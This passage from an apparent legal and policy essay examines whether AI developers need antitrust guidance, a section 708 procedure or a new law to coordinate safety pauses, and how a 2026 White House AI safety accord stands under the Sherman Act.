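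Critics of the large AI companies also distrusted the request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks, to use until the country has better political leadership. The companies' motives matter because they know much more about their models than the public does and could exaggerate a danger. But even a sincere request could lead to a badly written exemption. Congress would need to ask what the exemption would let the companies do and who would notice if they abused it.

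The antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 mostly preferred guidance to an exemption. Several suggested business review letters, and one also mentioned FTC advisory opinions and asked the agencies to respond promptly. Another argued that Congress was unlikely to write a sensible exemption for every case. One pointed out that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law, which is useful when the technology changes quickly.

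Not all of them thought guidance was the answer. One wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives don't protect the public. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. A third would accept either guidance or an exemption for explicit coordination, and feared a slippery slope without one.

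Agency guidance makes sense for shared tests and warnings, which are probably legal already. It would do little for a paid pause, because the agencies can't stop private lawsuits or change the per se rule. A developer deciding whether to give up months of work would also worry that the agencies might withdraw their guidance during the pause. Supporters of paid pauses therefore have to argue for section 708 or a new law.

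### What the White House accord allows

On September 29, 2026, Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to stop the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team would check these controls, an outside auditor would assess them, and independent board members would oversee the work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

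None of these commitments requires a company to slow down or lets it pay a competitor to do so. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

A president cannot waive the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary accord. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* argued that federal officials had known about their plan to buy surplus gasoline and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that even if officials had "winked at" such programmes, the companies had no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set out for obtaining it.

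AI developers are in a similar position. Section 708 gives them a procedure, but that procedure requires written findings and official supervision that the accord's reported terms don't include. The promise to meet about standards could still help them, because it gives them an innocent reason to be in contact and makes a federal lawsuit over the meetings themselves less likely. But if the companies used those meetings to agree to delay their models, private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* could sue.
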